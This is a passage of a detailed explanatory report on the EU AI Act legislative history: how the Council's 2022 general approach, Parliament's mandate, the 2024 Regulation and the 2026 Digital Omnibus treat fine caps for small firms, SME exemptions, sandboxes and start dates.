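# The Council of the EU on AI Act fines, relief for small firms and start dates

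## How the Council reached its position, and the texts to compare

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It binds firms and public bodies in every member state directly, although each state writes its own rules on penalties. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, made the law together. The Council settled on its own version on 6 December 2022, about a year and a half before the law was final. That version had lower caps on fines for small firms, freed some of them from certain duties, and gave everyone 36 months before most of the rules would apply. The EU reopened all three subjects in 2026, in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

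The Act sorts AI systems by risk and general-purpose AI models by capability, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Article 5 bans prohibited practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (the firms that develop them and put them on the market) must first meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and technical documentation. Stand-alone high-risk systems are those whose uses are listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, which apply to things like lifts, toys and medical devices. Some further systems carry only transparency duties. For instance, providers of systems that generate images or text must mark the output as artificial.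 General-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, have their own chapter, which the Council and Parliament added to the Commission's proposal. The Act leaves minimal-risk systems largely alone.

### How the EU makes a law of this kind

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which each decide what changes they want. The Council's agreed position at this stage is called its general approach. Parliament and the Council each have a negotiating mandate, which is the text they authorise their negotiators to defend. None of these texts binds anyone outside the negotiations, so firms never had to comply with the general approach of 2022.

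Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet, with the Commission present, in sessions called trilogues. The EU treaties do not provide for trilogues. Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the formal steps, and the 2026 amendment shows how the informal deal fits with them. The negotiators struck their deal on 7 May. On 13 May the Council's representative promised by letter that the Council would approve Parliament's position. Parliament's resolution of 16 June, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), records that promise. After receiving it, Parliament adopted the agreed text as its "position at first reading". In a procedural note of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Council officials advised ministers to approve the text as an "A"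 item, meaning without debate. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that ministers did so on 29 June in Luxembourg, at a meeting on employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs.

The final text is formally Parliament's position, which the Council approves, so the only way to see which institution won a given point is to compare the earlier drafts.

### The Council's work in 2021 and 2022

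National officials in the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, rather than ministers, did most of the drafting. The government that holds the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, steers the work and writes the successive drafts, known as compromise texts. Document 14954/22, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), contains the text that ministers adopted and a short history of how the officials arrived at it.

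The working party started under the Portuguese presidency, with meetings and workshops between April and June 2021. Slovenia, which held the presidency next, wrote the first compromise text, but only for Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes. It also held an informal half-day meeting of telecom ministers on the AI Act alone. France redrafted Articles 8 to 85 and the remaining annexes, including the articles on fines (then Article 71) and start dates (then Article 85), and presented the first complete compromise on 17 June 2022.

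The Czech presidency took over in July 2022 and continued revising the text. It held a policy debate on 5 July, based on an options paper, and used the results to draft a second compromise. The working party discussed a third on 22 and 29 September, and governments then sent written comments. A fourth was discussed on 25 October and 8 November, and the final version followed.

On 18 November 2022 that version went to the Permanent Representatives Committee (Coreper), where the member states' ambassadors to the EU prepare the ministers' decisions. The ambassadors agreed unanimously to send it on unchanged, although the treaty requires only a qualified majority of governments to pass a law like the AI Act. Some press reports, such as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, described the ambassadors' agreement as the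 Council's adoption, but the telecom ministers did not adopt the general approach until 6 December. That day Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, spoke of "a delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights.

The measures for small firms were part of a wider effort to make the Commission's proposal narrower and easier to comply with. The Council limited the definition of an AI system to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It removed three uses from the high-risk list (deep fake detection by police, crime analytics, and checks on whether travel documents are authentic) and added two, critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. It also excluded systems from the high-risk class if they were unlikely to cause serious harm. In some places it widened the proposal, for example by extending the ban on social scoring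 to private companies.

The covering note's summary of the main changes includes "more proportionate caps" on fines for SMEs and start-ups, in Article 71, and "limited and clearly specified derogations" for smaller companies, in a new Article 55a. The 36-month wait appears neither there nor in the press release of 6 December, *Council of EU* (2022), so someone who followed the file only through the Council's announcements could easily have missed that it wanted a longer wait.

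### The texts in order

Eight texts matter for the comparison. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the Commission's 2021 proposal and the Council's own decisions but leaves out both of Parliament's mandates and the Commission's 2025 proposal. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a post from Parliament's research service, gives the dates of the 2025 proposal and Parliament's 2026 mandate.

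- 21 April 2021: the Commission's proposal for the AI Act.
- 6 December 2022: the Council's general approach, document 14954/22.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament's negotiating mandate, in the form of amendments to the Commission's proposal.
- 13 June 2024: Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act itself. The negotiators had reached their deal on 9 December 2023 and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.
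- 19 November 2025: the Commission's proposal to amend the Act.
- 13 March 2026: the Council's negotiating mandate on that proposal.
- 26 March 2026: Parliament's negotiating mandate.
- 8 July 2026: Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council took its decision on 29 June, the Official Journal published the act on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

Sources differ on the last entry. European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026 as the date the two institutions adopted the amending law. The act itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives 16 June for Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision, and the Council's voting record matches the act.

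The Council agreed its 2026 mandate less than four months after the Commission's proposal, whereas its 2022 general approach had taken more than nineteen. This time the file went through a different body of national officials, the Antici Group (Simplification), which was already on its third compromise text when it met on 9 March, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). Four days later the ambassadors agreed the mandate themselves. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) of their meeting identifies the text as document 6969/26 REV 1 and notes statements by Belgium, Germany and Greece. There may have been a later version. The Austrian parliament's register of EU papers has an entry dated 17 April, Austrian Parliament's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), which links to the ambassadors' meeting of 22 April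 but doesn't show whether they agreed to the revised mandate.

The amendment had to pass quickly because most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, including the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems that the amendment was meant to postpone. The amendment entered into force six days before that date.

### Dates, caps and the size of a firm

Entry into force is the day a regulation becomes law. The date of application is the later day from which people have to obey a given rule, and the transition period is the time between the two. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has several dates of application, of which the general one is 2 August 2026. The institutions use these terms loosely. The Council of the EU writes on its timeline that most of the Act's rules "came into force" on 2 August 2026, but they had already been in force for two years and only started to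 apply that day. The 36 months in the general approach were a transition period, so they would have run from entry into force, whenever that came.

A fine cap is the highest administrative fine the law allows for a given type of infringement. The actual fine may be far lower, and member states may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures. A lower cap for small firms therefore reduces the largest fine they could face, but does not by itself determine what an authority would fine them for an ordinary breach.

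Whether a firm is "small" depends on two Commission recommendations. The first, Recommendation 2003/361/EC, defines micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The second, Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099, defines small mid-caps (SMCs), which are larger than SMEs but still much smaller than large firms.

| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance-sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
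| Small | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

A firm must stay below the staff limit but needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. For example, a company with 200 employees, a turnover of €60 million and a balance sheet of €40 million is still an SME. The limits for small mid-caps are exactly three times those for medium-sized firms. A firm generally also has to include the figures of companies that control it or that it controls, so a ten-person subsidiary of a multinational does not qualify as small.

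The Council could not have used the Commission's definition of small mid-caps in 2022, because the Commission did not define them for this purpose until May 2025. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the 2026 amending law added both definitions to Article 3 of the AI Act, as points 14a and 14b. Start-ups have no size limit of their own. The amended Act refers to "SMEs, including start-ups", and under that wording a start-up qualifies for SME treatment because of its size, not its age.

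The article numbers also differ between the texts, as the drafts of 2021 to 2023 share one numbering and the final law has another. Fines moved from Article 71 to Article 99, the rules for systems already on the market from Article 83 to Article 111, and entry into force and application from Article 85 to Article 113. The list of EU product laws, Annex II in the drafts, is now Annex I. Much of the shift comes from articles that the legislators added during the negotiations under numbers like 55a and 68b, and that got whole numbers in the final law. The 2026 amendments use lettered numbers again, such as Article 4a, Article 60a and, for fines on small mid-caps, paragraph 6a in Article 99.

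## Caps on fines for small firms

The AI Act sets its main fine caps using two figures, a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. For an ordinary company, the cap is the higher of the two. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already used this formula. The percentage is there for very large companies. A fine of €30 million would have little effect on a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, but 6% of that turnover is €6 billion.

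The Commission's 2021 proposal capped the highest fines at €30 million or 6% of turnover, whichever was higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the cap for every company below that level would have been €30 million. That is 60% of turnover for a company with sales of €50 million and 300% for one with sales of €10 million. The same threshold applied to the lower tiers of €20 million or 4% and €10 million or 2%.

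The Commission made some allowance for size in two provisions, which EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, prints beside Parliament's amendments. One required penalties to take "particular account" of the interests and economic viability of small-scale providers and start-ups. The other required authorities to consider a firm's size and market share when deciding a fine. Neither lowered the cap, so a start-up would have had to rely on the authority's discretion to keep its fine well below the maximum.

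### The Council's percentages

On 5 May 2022, national officials in the Council examined a French presidency draft that kept the Commission's two upper tiers of fines, 6% and 4% of worldwide turnover, but capped SMEs and start-ups at 3% in both, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable*. A small firm would therefore have faced the same maximum fine for a prohibited practice as for, for example, an importer's failure to check a system's documents.

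The ministers adopted a more graduated version in December. Article 71 of the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) kept all three of the Commission's pairs of figures but halved the percentages for SMEs to 3%, 2% and 1%. The fixed sums did not apply to SMEs, which mattered far more than the halving. For a firm with a turnover of €10 million, dropping the fixed sum cuts the top cap from €30 million to €600,000. Halving the percentage then takes off another €300,000.

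The Council's caps covered any SME that broke the rules, whatever its role. A small recruitment agency that misused a hiring system it had bought would have had the same 2% cap as a small firm that built the system.

The Council also added four criteria for setting the fine itself, in Article 71(6):

- whether the firm acted intentionally or negligently
- what it did to remedy the infringement and limit the effects
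- whether other authorities had already fined it under other laws for the same conduct
- any other aggravating or mitigating factor, such as money the firm made from the infringement.

The third of these is useful because one AI system can easily break two laws. For example, a firm that trains a hiring tool on unlawfully collected CVs might owe fines under both the GDPR and the AI Act. The Council also added annual turnover to the Commission's "size and market share", so an SME's turnover would have counted twice, first in setting the cap and then in setting the fine below it.

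### The tiers in the four texts

| Infringement | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €30m or 6% | €30m or 6% | €40m or 7% | €35m or 7% |
| Data quality in high-risk systems (Article 10) | €30m or 6% | €20m or 4% | €20m or 4% | €15m or 3% |
| Information for those who use high-risk systems (Article 13) | €20m or 4% | €20m or 4% | €20m or 4% | €15m or 3% |
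| Most other duties | €20m or 4% | €20m or 4% | €10m or 2% | €15m or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €10m or 2% | €10m or 2% | €5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1% |
| Cap for SMEs | none | 3%, 2% or 1% of turnover, no fixed sum | none | the lower of the two figures |

The Commission had put bad training data in the same tier of fines as prohibited practices. The Council moved data quality to the middle tier through Article 16, which makes providers responsible for meeting all the requirements on high-risk systems. Parliament added a fourth tier for data quality and the duty to give users adequate information, and halved the caps for almost everything below it.

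The texts also differ in what "most other duties" means. The Commission and Parliament covered any requirement in the regulation, while the Council listed the duties of providers, importers, distributors, users, authorised representatives and notified bodies (the organisations that certify some high-risk systems), plus the transparency duties. The middle tier in the 2024 law, *Article 99*, paragraph 4, has a similar list without the Council's entries for general-purpose AI. For a duty outside that list, such as training staff to understand AI, the Act sets no figure and each member state decides the penalty.

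In the 2024 wording, as copied in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, the top tier of fines combines Parliament's percentage with a fixed sum exactly halfway between the Council's and Parliament's. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes the bottom tier and Article 99(6), which caps fines for SMEs at the percentage or the fixed sum, "whichever thereof is lower".

Parliament's 2023 text had no separate cap on fines for SMEs. Parliament was amending the Commission's proposal, which never had one, so there was none to delete. A European Parliament committee draft of 21 October 2022, six weeks before the Council's general approach, already set the top fine at €40 million or 7%, with nothing separate for small firms. Parliament also slightly softened the general instruction on small firms' interests, from taking "particular account" of them to taking them into account.

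It did offer small firms a different protection. One amendment would have stopped companies from using contracts to shift fines onto each other, so a large customer could not have made a small supplier pay the customer's fine. The final law omits this clause.

### What a small firm could have owed

Take an SME with a worldwide turnover of €10 million. Its maximum fine under each text would be:

| Infringement | Commission | Council | Parliament | AI Act, 2024 |
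|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €30m | €0.3m | €40m | €0.7m |
| Bad data in a high-risk system | €30m | €0.2m | €20m | €0.3m |
| Most other duties | €20m | €0.2m | €10m | €0.3m |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10m | €0.1m | €5m | €0.1m |

The 2024 law is much closer to the Council's text than to the other two. The Council removed the fixed sum from the SME clause and the final law keeps it as an alternative, but this difference hardly ever matters. The fixed sum is lower than the percentage only above €500 million of turnover (€750 million in the bottom tier), and a company that large is an SME only if it has fewer than 250 staff and a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A commodity trader might meet both conditions, but an AI company is unlikely to.

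The Council was the only one of the three institutions to ask for a cap based on turnover alone, and it got one. It did not get the lower rates it had proposed for SMEs, which now face the same percentages as large companies. Those percentages are more than double the Council's figure for prohibited practices, one and a half times its figure for the middle tier, and the same as its figure for the lowest tier.

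### Firms with no turnover

Many AI start-ups spend years developing a product before they sell anything. The Council capped fines for small firms at 3% of turnover, so on a literal reading the cap for a start-up with no turnover was zero. The 2024 law has the same result, because it caps a small firm's fine at the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum of up to €35 million. Neither Article 71 of the general approach nor Article 99 of the Act sets a minimum cap or a rule for firms with no turnover.

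A company with 100 employees, no sales and €500 million from investors is still an SME if no larger company controls it, because its turnover alone meets the financial test.

An authority that wanted to fine a company without turnover could argue that penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and that a fine of zero does not meet that standard. It could also argue that without turnover there is no percentage to compare, so the fixed sum is the only figure left. The company would answer that the wording is clear and that courts should not interpret a penalty clause against the person who has to pay. It isn't obvious who would win. The authority would still have other tools, such as warnings and orders to withdraw a system from the market.

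### Providers of general-purpose models

Article 99(6) applies to the fines in Article 99. Fines on providers of general-purpose AI models are covered by Article 101, under which the Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, has no exception for SMEs or small mid-caps.

A model provider with a turnover of €10 million could owe up to €15 million for failing to hand over a document the Commission had requested, but its cap for selling a banned social-scoring system would be only €0.7 million. A €15 million fine on such a firm is unlikely, because the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and has to consider proportionality. But the firm still depends on the authority's restraint, which is the position the Council wanted to get SMEs out of.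 The law firm CMS assumes that the Commission could impose an Article 101 fine on top of one under Article 99 if the same product is a high-risk system.

The Council's 2022 text put the duties on general-purpose AI in the middle tier of fines, where an SME's cap was 2% of turnover, and separately exempted most small firms from those duties. Small firms lost this relief on fines when the negotiators gave general-purpose models their own chapter and penalties.

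The 2026 amendment did not change Article 101, but it sharpened the contrast between the caps for models and those for AI systems. It gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, wider powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Under the adopted text from the Council of the EU, Article 99(3) to (7), including the lower caps for smaller firms, applies when the AI Office fines the provider of such a system. A company with a turnover of €10 million that builds a chatbot on its own model therefore faces a cap of €0.3 million for most faults in the chatbot and €15 million for faults in the model.

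The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a firm's average daily income or turnover to make it cooperate. For this company the maximum would be about €1,400 a day, if "average daily" applies to turnover as well as income.

### Small mid-caps and the 2026 exception

Until 2026, the ordinary caps applied to a firm as soon as it outgrew the SME definition. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding small mid-caps to Article 99(6), which would have given them the lower cap in all three tiers of fines. The final law instead adds Article 99(6a), which gives them the lower cap for breaches of most duties (Article 99(4)) and for misleading information (Article 99(5)), but not for prohibited practices (Article 99(3)).

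The exception came from Parliament. A table in the Council's draft revised mandate of 17 April 2026 compares the three institutions' texts with the draft agreement. The Council's text follows the Commission's and changes only the word order. Parliament's text has a separate paragraph 6a, limited to the two lower tiers, and the draft agreement gives Parliament's mandate as the origin of this provision.

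Parliament had wanted a further exception, for small mid-caps that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models), but the negotiators dropped it. It would have changed little, because Article 101 sets the fines for those models.

The Council does not seem to have contested this. Negotiators had marked the paragraph as agreed by 17 April, and it was not among the five political issues left for the trilogue of 28 April. The presidency told the ambassadors that everything marked as agreed fell within the Council's mandate, although that mandate had given small mid-caps relief in all three tiers.

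For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million, the caps compare as follows:

| Infringement | AI Act, 2024 | Council mandate, March 2026 | Amended Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35m | €10.5m | €35m |
| Most other duties | €15m | €4.5m | €4.5m |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5m | €1.5m | €1.5m |

The amendment also extended the middle-tier fines to the duties in Article 25(2) and (4). These cover cooperation between companies that contribute to a high-risk system, for instance when one firm takes over another's system and needs its documentation. The April draft would have applied to providers and "third parties", which could have included many small suppliers of components. The adopted text applies to "providers and operators" instead. The Act defines operators as providers, deployers, importers and the like, so a firm that only supplies a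 component may fall outside that definition.

### Should the cap depend on size?

The argument against size-based caps is that a system's harm does not depend on its maker's sales, since a firm of ten people can release software that affects millions. Of the drafts, Parliament's 2023 mandate came closest to this view. It had no SME cap, and an amendment to Article 71(6) would have required authorities to consider the system's purpose, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered.

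This argument is strongest for prohibited practices. The 2026 amendment prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to its recitals, such systems "enable abuse at scale". Suppose a small firm earns €1 million a year from a "nudification" app. The AI Act caps its fine at €70,000, and the Council's 2022 percentages would have capped it at €30,000. An authority can treat the firm's profits as an aggravating factor, but it cannot exceed the cap to recover them.

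The argument for lower caps is that fines should be proportionate to a firm's size. A €30 million fine would bankrupt a firm with €10 million in sales, and the part the firm could never pay adds little deterrence. A cap that high may still deter investors and careful founders, because they cannot rule out the maximum fine. An order to withdraw a system can also cost a one-product company all its revenue, and the people behind the worst uses may face criminal charges.

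Recital 6 of the 2026 amendment argues for proportionate treatment of small mid-caps because they face "challenges similar to SMEs in relation to administrative burden", and it calls for a smooth transition as firms grow. This is a good reason for lower caps on fines for documentation or reporting failures, where a small compliance team is more likely to make honest mistakes. It is a weaker reason for lower caps on fines for prohibited practices, because avoiding the sale of a banned product takes little administrative work. Parliament's exception for small mid-caps is consistent with this distinction.

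But the law does not apply the distinction to SMEs, which keep the lower figure even for prohibited practices. An SME with 240 employees and a turnover of €50 million has a cap of €3.5 million for these practices. If it grows to 260 employees on the same turnover and becomes a small mid-cap, the cap rises to €35 million, or 70% of its annual turnover. That increase is hard to reconcile with a smooth transition, and a fine of that size could easily close the larger firm too.

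Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the authorities. In 2023, Parliament wanted to keep the cap high and give them a long list of criteria, so that they could punish a small firm severely if it had done great damage. The Council preferred a limit that no authority could exceed. The 2024 law has both. Article 99(7) contains Parliament's wording on affected people and damage, and Article 99(6) sets the SME limit, which prevails where the two conflict.

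## Relief from duties other than fines

The Council lowered the caps on fines for small firms and also reduced their duties. Its general approach gave them practical support, let them prepare simpler technical documentation, and exempted some of them from two sets of duties.

### Support and lighter paperwork

Article 55 of the Council's general approach required member states to give SMEs that met the selection criteria priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Member states also had to run training on the regulation and, where appropriate, open a channel for questions. Most of this was already in the Commission's proposal. The Council added four tasks for the Commission: supplying templates if the AI Board (a body of member state representatives) asked for them, running a single information platform, organising publicity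 campaigns, and promoting good practice in public procurement.

SMEs would also have paid lower fees for conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements. This would not have helped most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, because they checked their own compliance under the draft of Article 43 on which Estonia commented in a Council working paper in April 2022. Only biometric systems might have needed a notified body, which is an outside assessor. A small firm selling a hiring tool, for example, would have had no fee to reduce, and its costs would have been mostly staff time and paperwork.

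The Council's change to Article 11 gave SMEs more freedom in how they prepared technical documentation, the file from which an authority can check how a provider built and tested a high-risk system. Annex IV lists what the file must contain, but SMEs could instead submit equivalent documents that met the same objectives, unless the authority considered them inappropriate. They still had to show that their systems complied.

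### The two exemptions in Article 55a

The first paragraph of Article 55a freed microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff) from Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. This consists of written policies, procedures and instructions on matters including the firm's strategy for complying with the regulation, how it checks its designs, and how it tests the AI system before, during and after development.

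The second paragraph limited the exemption. Microenterprises still had to meet every other requirement, and the Council specifically named those on risk management (Article 9), monitoring the system after sale (Article 61) and reporting serious incidents (Article 62). Providers had to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Article 61 also has its own documentation duty, so exempt microenterprises would still have had to produce some documentation.

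In one of the procedures for biometric systems, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system together with its technical documentation. The exemption in Article 55a includes no rule for what the body should assess if the provider is a microenterprise without such a system.

The third paragraph exempted all SMEs, not just microenterprises, from Article 4b on general-purpose AI. That article would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission specified how in an implementing act, so the Council was exempting SMEs from duties that had not yet been set out in detail. A firm with 200 staff could have supplied a general-purpose system to thousands of businesses without any duties under Article 4b. The article also covered the information that suppliers give to firms building high-risk systems on top of theirs, so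 firms building on an SME's system might have had to obtain that information by contract.

### Italy's objection

In its written comments on the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), due by 2 September, Italy questioned the Article 17 exemption and asked for its rationale and expected consequences. It argued that if a system is high-risk because of its intended use, the provider's size cannot justify disapplying Article 17. The argument against size-based fine caps is much the same. Italy was open to a "more proportionate approach" for microenterprises.

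The ministers kept the exemption in December. The covering note justifies the measures for smaller companies by citing the administrative burden those companies face. That burden is a real problem, but citing it doesn't answer Italy's point about risk.

A better defence of the exemption is that in a firm of eight people, those who would write the procedures are also those who would follow them, and that the duties most directly concerned with harm stayed in place. But a very small firm can lose most of what it knows about a system when one engineer leaves, and written procedures protect against that. A shorter set of procedures, which is roughly what Italy had in mind, seems more sensible than none.

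### Partner and linked enterprises

The draft that Italy commented on exempted firms by size alone. By December the Council also required, for both exemptions, that the firm have no partner or linked enterprises. Article 3 of the annex to Recommendation 2003/361/EC defines these terms.

- Two firms are partners if one holds at least 25% of the capital or voting rights of the other and they are not linked.
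- They are linked if one controls the other, usually through a majority of the voting rights, but also through the right to appoint most of the board or through a contract that gives it a dominant influence.

Some investors can hold 25% or more of a firm without becoming partners, as long as they do not control it. They include venture capital companies, universities and business angels investing up to €1.25 million.

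A start-up with eight staff loses both exemptions if a large company holds 30% of it, because the large company is then a partner. It would lose them on headcount anyway, because the recommendation adds a partner's staff to the firm's own in proportion to the stake. If the large company has 10,000 employees, the start-up counts as having 3,008 and is not an SME.

The extra condition matters more when the partner is small. If a consultancy with five staff holds the 30%, the start-up counts as having 9.5 staff and is still a microenterprise (assuming its finances are within the limits), but Article 55a would still have excluded it. The SME fine caps had no such condition, so the start-up would have had the lower cap but not the exemption from Article 17.

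| Who holds the shares in the eight-person start-up | Relationship | Article 55a exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, 20% | none | kept |
| Large company, 30% | partner | lost |
| Large company, 60% | linked | lost |
| Five-person consultancy, 30% | partner | lost |
| Venture capital company, 30%, without control | none | kept |

A start-up that bought a quarter of another firm would also have lost the exemptions, even if no outsider owned shares in the start-up, because the other firm would have counted as its partner.

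### Immunity from fines in a sandbox

Under Article 53(3) of the general approach, authorities could not fine a sandbox participant that respected the plan and terms agreed with them and followed their guidance in good faith. Providers of any size could benefit, but priority access to sandboxes would have made this protection more valuable to SMEs.

Suppose a start-up tests a system for sorting emergency patients and the data turn out to be worse than the regulation allows. The authority cannot fine the start-up if it has followed the plan and the guidance. The start-up can still be liable under ordinary liability law if the system harms a patient, and it loses its immunity from fines if it runs an extra trial outside the plan.

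Under the Council's text, the immunity from fines covered breaches of EU and national law on the supervised system, not just breaches of the AI Act. But the paragraph refers only to "the authorities", apparently those supervising the sandbox. A data protection authority that had taken no part in the sandbox might therefore have argued that it could still impose a fine.

The Commission had proposed no immunity and had wanted firms to mitigate any significant risk immediately or suspend testing. The Council replaced this rule with more flexible supervision. Parliament kept a stricter version of the Commission's rule and offered immunity only from fines under the AI Act. It also wanted systems leaving a sandbox to be presumed to meet the requirements that the authority had assessed there, whereas under the Council's text assessors could only take the sandbox report into account.

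For a small firm, the main weakness of the Council's scheme was that member states did not have to open a sandbox. Parliament wanted at least one in every country. In a Council note of July 2023, the presidency asked governments whether they could accept this, possibly by sharing a sandbox with other countries. They eventually accepted the requirement. The Council also allowed providers of stand-alone high-risk systems to test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox for up to 12 months if the authority had not objected within 30 days, but this gave them no immunity from fines.

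### Parliament's approach and the 2024 law

Parliament proposed nothing like Article 55a, but it did propose Article 28a to protect SMEs and start-ups from larger companies. An unfair contract term concerning tools, services or components for a high-risk system would not have bound the smaller firm if the other company had imposed it, meaning that the smaller firm had tried to negotiate the term and failed. The 2024 law omits this rule. It lets the AI Office recommend voluntary model terms, but these are of little help to a supplier whose customer refuses to use them.

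| Subject | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | SMEs may use equivalent documents | SMEs may use equivalent documents, if the authority approves | SMEs may use a simplified form |
| Quality management | microenterprises without partners exempt | no exemption | simplified for microenterprises without partners |
| General-purpose AI | SMEs without partners exempt | no exemption | no exemption |
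| Fines in a sandbox | immunity under the AI Act and other laws | immunity under the AI Act | immunity under the AI Act, and under other laws if the authority responsible took part |
| Unfair contract terms | no rule | not binding on SMEs | voluntary model terms |

The quality management exemption became a simplified procedure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 63*, microenterprises without partner or linked enterprises can follow a simpler version of the quality management system, for which the Commission is to write guidelines. The list of remaining duties is also longer than the Council's. It includes data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, as well as risk management, monitoring and incident reporting. The result is closer to Italy's position than to the Council's.

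The exemption for general-purpose AI disappeared. A recital calls for simplified ways for small model providers to comply, but a recital can't remove a duty. A ten-person provider must therefore have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, just as a large one must.

The Council would have let SMEs choose their own format for technical documentation, but an authority could have rejected it. The 2024 law instead lets them use a simplified form designed by the Commission, and notified bodies must accept it. Article 62, which replaced Article 55, combines support measures from the Council and Parliament, including Parliament's idea of helping SMEs take part in writing technical standards.

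### What the 2026 amendment extended, and to whom

The 2026 amendment extended some of these measures to all SMEs and others to small mid-caps. In the adopted text from the Council of the EU, small mid-caps may also use the simplified documentation form. All SMEs, rather than only microenterprises, may use the simplified quality management procedure in Article 63, but small mid-caps may not. The legislators did not change Article 62, so small mid-caps are not entitled to lower assessment fees or to priority in national sandboxes. They do get priority in the EU-level sandbox that the AI Office may now set up for the systems it supervises.

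| Relief in the amended Act | Microenterprises | Other SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | yes | yes | yes, since 2026 |
| Simplified quality management | yes, if no partner or linked enterprise | yes, since 2026, on the same condition | no |
| Lower conformity assessment fees | yes | yes | no |
| Priority in national sandboxes | yes | yes | no |
| Priority in an AI Office sandbox | yes, since 2026 | yes, since 2026 | yes, since 2026 |

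The presidency's draft of February 2026, which the Council of the EU reproduced with member states' comments, included a recital stating that the measures for small-scale providers "should be extended to SMCs". The adopted recital adds "where appropriate" and refers to safeguarding the level of protection.

Small mid-caps can still rely on Article 17(2), which requires a provider's quality management to be proportionate to its size. The amendment names SMEs and small mid-caps there, but this mostly adds emphasis, since the principle already applied to every provider. The same paragraph requires all providers to keep the rigour needed for their systems to comply. Article 63 has a similar limit, as its simplified procedure may not affect the level of protection. These clauses come closest to answering Italy's objection, because they let a small firm do the paperwork differently but require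 its system to be as safe as any other provider's. How much work the simplified procedure saves depends on the Commission's guidelines, which determine the elements of quality management that a firm may simplify.

The legislators also loosened one duty for firms of every size, partly because of its cost to small ones. The 2024 law required providers and deployers (those who use AI systems professionally) to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. The presidency's February draft would instead have required governments and the Commission to encourage AI training for staff. Estonia wanted them to support firms instead, especially SMEs. Under the adopted Article 4, firms must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Governments and the Commission must help firms, especially SMEs.

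Article 63 still contains the ownership condition from 2022, and the condition's effect is stranger now that the article covers all SMEs. An independent company with 240 staff can use the simplified procedure, but an eight-person start-up with a five-person consultancy as its partner cannot.

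## When the rules start to apply

The longer transition period would have applied to everyone, unlike the lower fine caps and lighter duties, which were only for small firms. Article 85 of the Council of the EU's general approach set the date of application at 36 months after entry into force. The rules on authorities and notified bodies, and Article 71 on penalties, would have applied after 12 months. These had to come first because governments need to appoint authorities, approve assessors and write national penalty rules before anyone can enforce duties on firms.

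The Commission had proposed that most rules apply after 24 months, those on penalties after 12 and those on authorities and notified bodies after only three. In May 2022 the French presidency suggested 36 months instead of 24, to give member states more time to prepare, as Agence Europe reported. The presidency's draft, a Council of the EU document in French, also raised the period for authorities and notified bodies to 12 months and cited several governments' concerns about governance. Firms would have benefited just as much as governments from the extra year.

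Parliament does not appear to have changed the Commission's periods in June 2023, so negotiations started with Parliament at 24 months and the Council at 36.

### A start in stages

The agreed transition periods differ across parts of the Act. *Article 113*, a page on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, lists them.

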